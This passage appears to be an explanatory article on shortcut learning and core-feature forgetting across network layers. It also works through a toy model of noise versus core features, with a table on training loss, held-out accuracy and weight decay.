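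Suppose a network trained on clean data has a 10% error rate on clean test images, and one trained on skewed data has a 40% error rate. If the researchers combine feature layers trained on skewed data with a readout trained on clean data and the error rate is 25%, the better readout has removed 15 of the 30 extra percentage points. The other 15 points come from core features that the earlier layers do not supply in usable form, which the researchers call core feature forgetting. The reverse combination, with clean feature layers and a skewed readout, measures how much the skewed layers increase a readout's use of the shortcut.

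Retraining part of a finished network can itself change what the network learns, so the team trained two networks side by side. The networks shared some layers, which learned from only one of two kinds of data. The other layers had two versions, one for each kind of data.

In four types of image network, no single block of layers accounted for the whole effect. Early layers contributed most to making the shortcut available and later layers to forgetting core features, but this pattern varied considerably. In networks that started from pretrained weights, the dataset and architecture explained 87% of the variation in where the shortcut was encoded. The shortcut's frequency and the optimiser explained 62% of the variation in where core features were lost.

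These results imply that last-layer retraining can only partly help, because the shortcut also harms several parts of the network besides the readout. "Forgetting" here refers to a difference between two networks after training, so the skewed network may never have learned the core feature. The comparison also doesn't show when the differences arose or whether the loss was flat at the time.

### Fitting noise, learning the core feature and generalising

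In Gning and Dohmatob's model, a weak core feature competes with many noise features. The model can be used to calculate separate times for fitting the training data, learning the core feature and generalising, which can be hard to tell apart on a plot of accuracy.

Let θ be the core feature's contribution to the output, where 1 is its ideal value, and let N be the typical size of the noise features' contribution on a new example. Held-out accuracy is Φ(θ/N), where Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution below x. The noise weights quickly fit whatever the core feature has not yet fit. With 400 examples, 360 noise features and no weight decay, N is therefore about 3 × (1 − θ), and the training loss is proportional to (1 − θ)².

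The table shows the earlier case, where the core feature is a hundredth as strong as a typical noise feature and θ starts at 0.01. Time is again the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, and the loss is relative to its level just after the noise features have fitted the training data.

| Time | Core contribution θ | Noise contribution N | Relative training loss | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
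| near 0 | 0.01 | 2.97 | 100% | 50% |
| 1,200 | 0.10 | 2.70 | 83% | 51% |
| 2,300 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 26% | 63% |
| 3,100 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 3% | 95% |
| 3,400 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1% | 99.9% |

The model gets nearly all training answers right from the first row of the table onward. The core feature's contribution then grows tenfold while the loss falls by only 17% and held-out accuracy hardly changes. But the loss falls much further as the model generalises, and is down 97% by the time held-out accuracy reaches 95%. So only the early growth of the core feature happens during something close to a plateau.

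When the number of noise features is close to the number of examples, the model can learn most of the core feature and still need much longer to generalise. With 395 noise features, the remaining noise contribution is about three times as large as with 360, so a core contribution of 0.83 gives only 71% held-out accuracy. The core contribution has to reach 0.94 for 95% accuracy.

Weight decay can separate the two events permanently by limiting how far the core contribution grows. With 360 noise features, a weight decay of 0.0005 would stop the contribution at 0.5. The model would have learned half of the core feature, but its held-out accuracy would stay at about 63%.

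The noise features, which Gning and Dohmatob call nuisance features, match the label only by chance in a particular training set, so they don't help on new examples even from the same source. They are therefore not spurious correlations in the sense used for colour or word order. Their fading influence corresponds to the removal of memorised answers in modular addition. Without weight decay, their influence eventually disappears, because the core feature leaves no training error for the noise to fit.

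The two also differ in how they change with more data. The chance correlation between a noise feature and the label is typically about 0.05 with 400 examples and about 0.005 with 40,000. In the example with 950 matching images, the correlation between colour and label is 0.9, and it would stay there however many images one collected from the same source.
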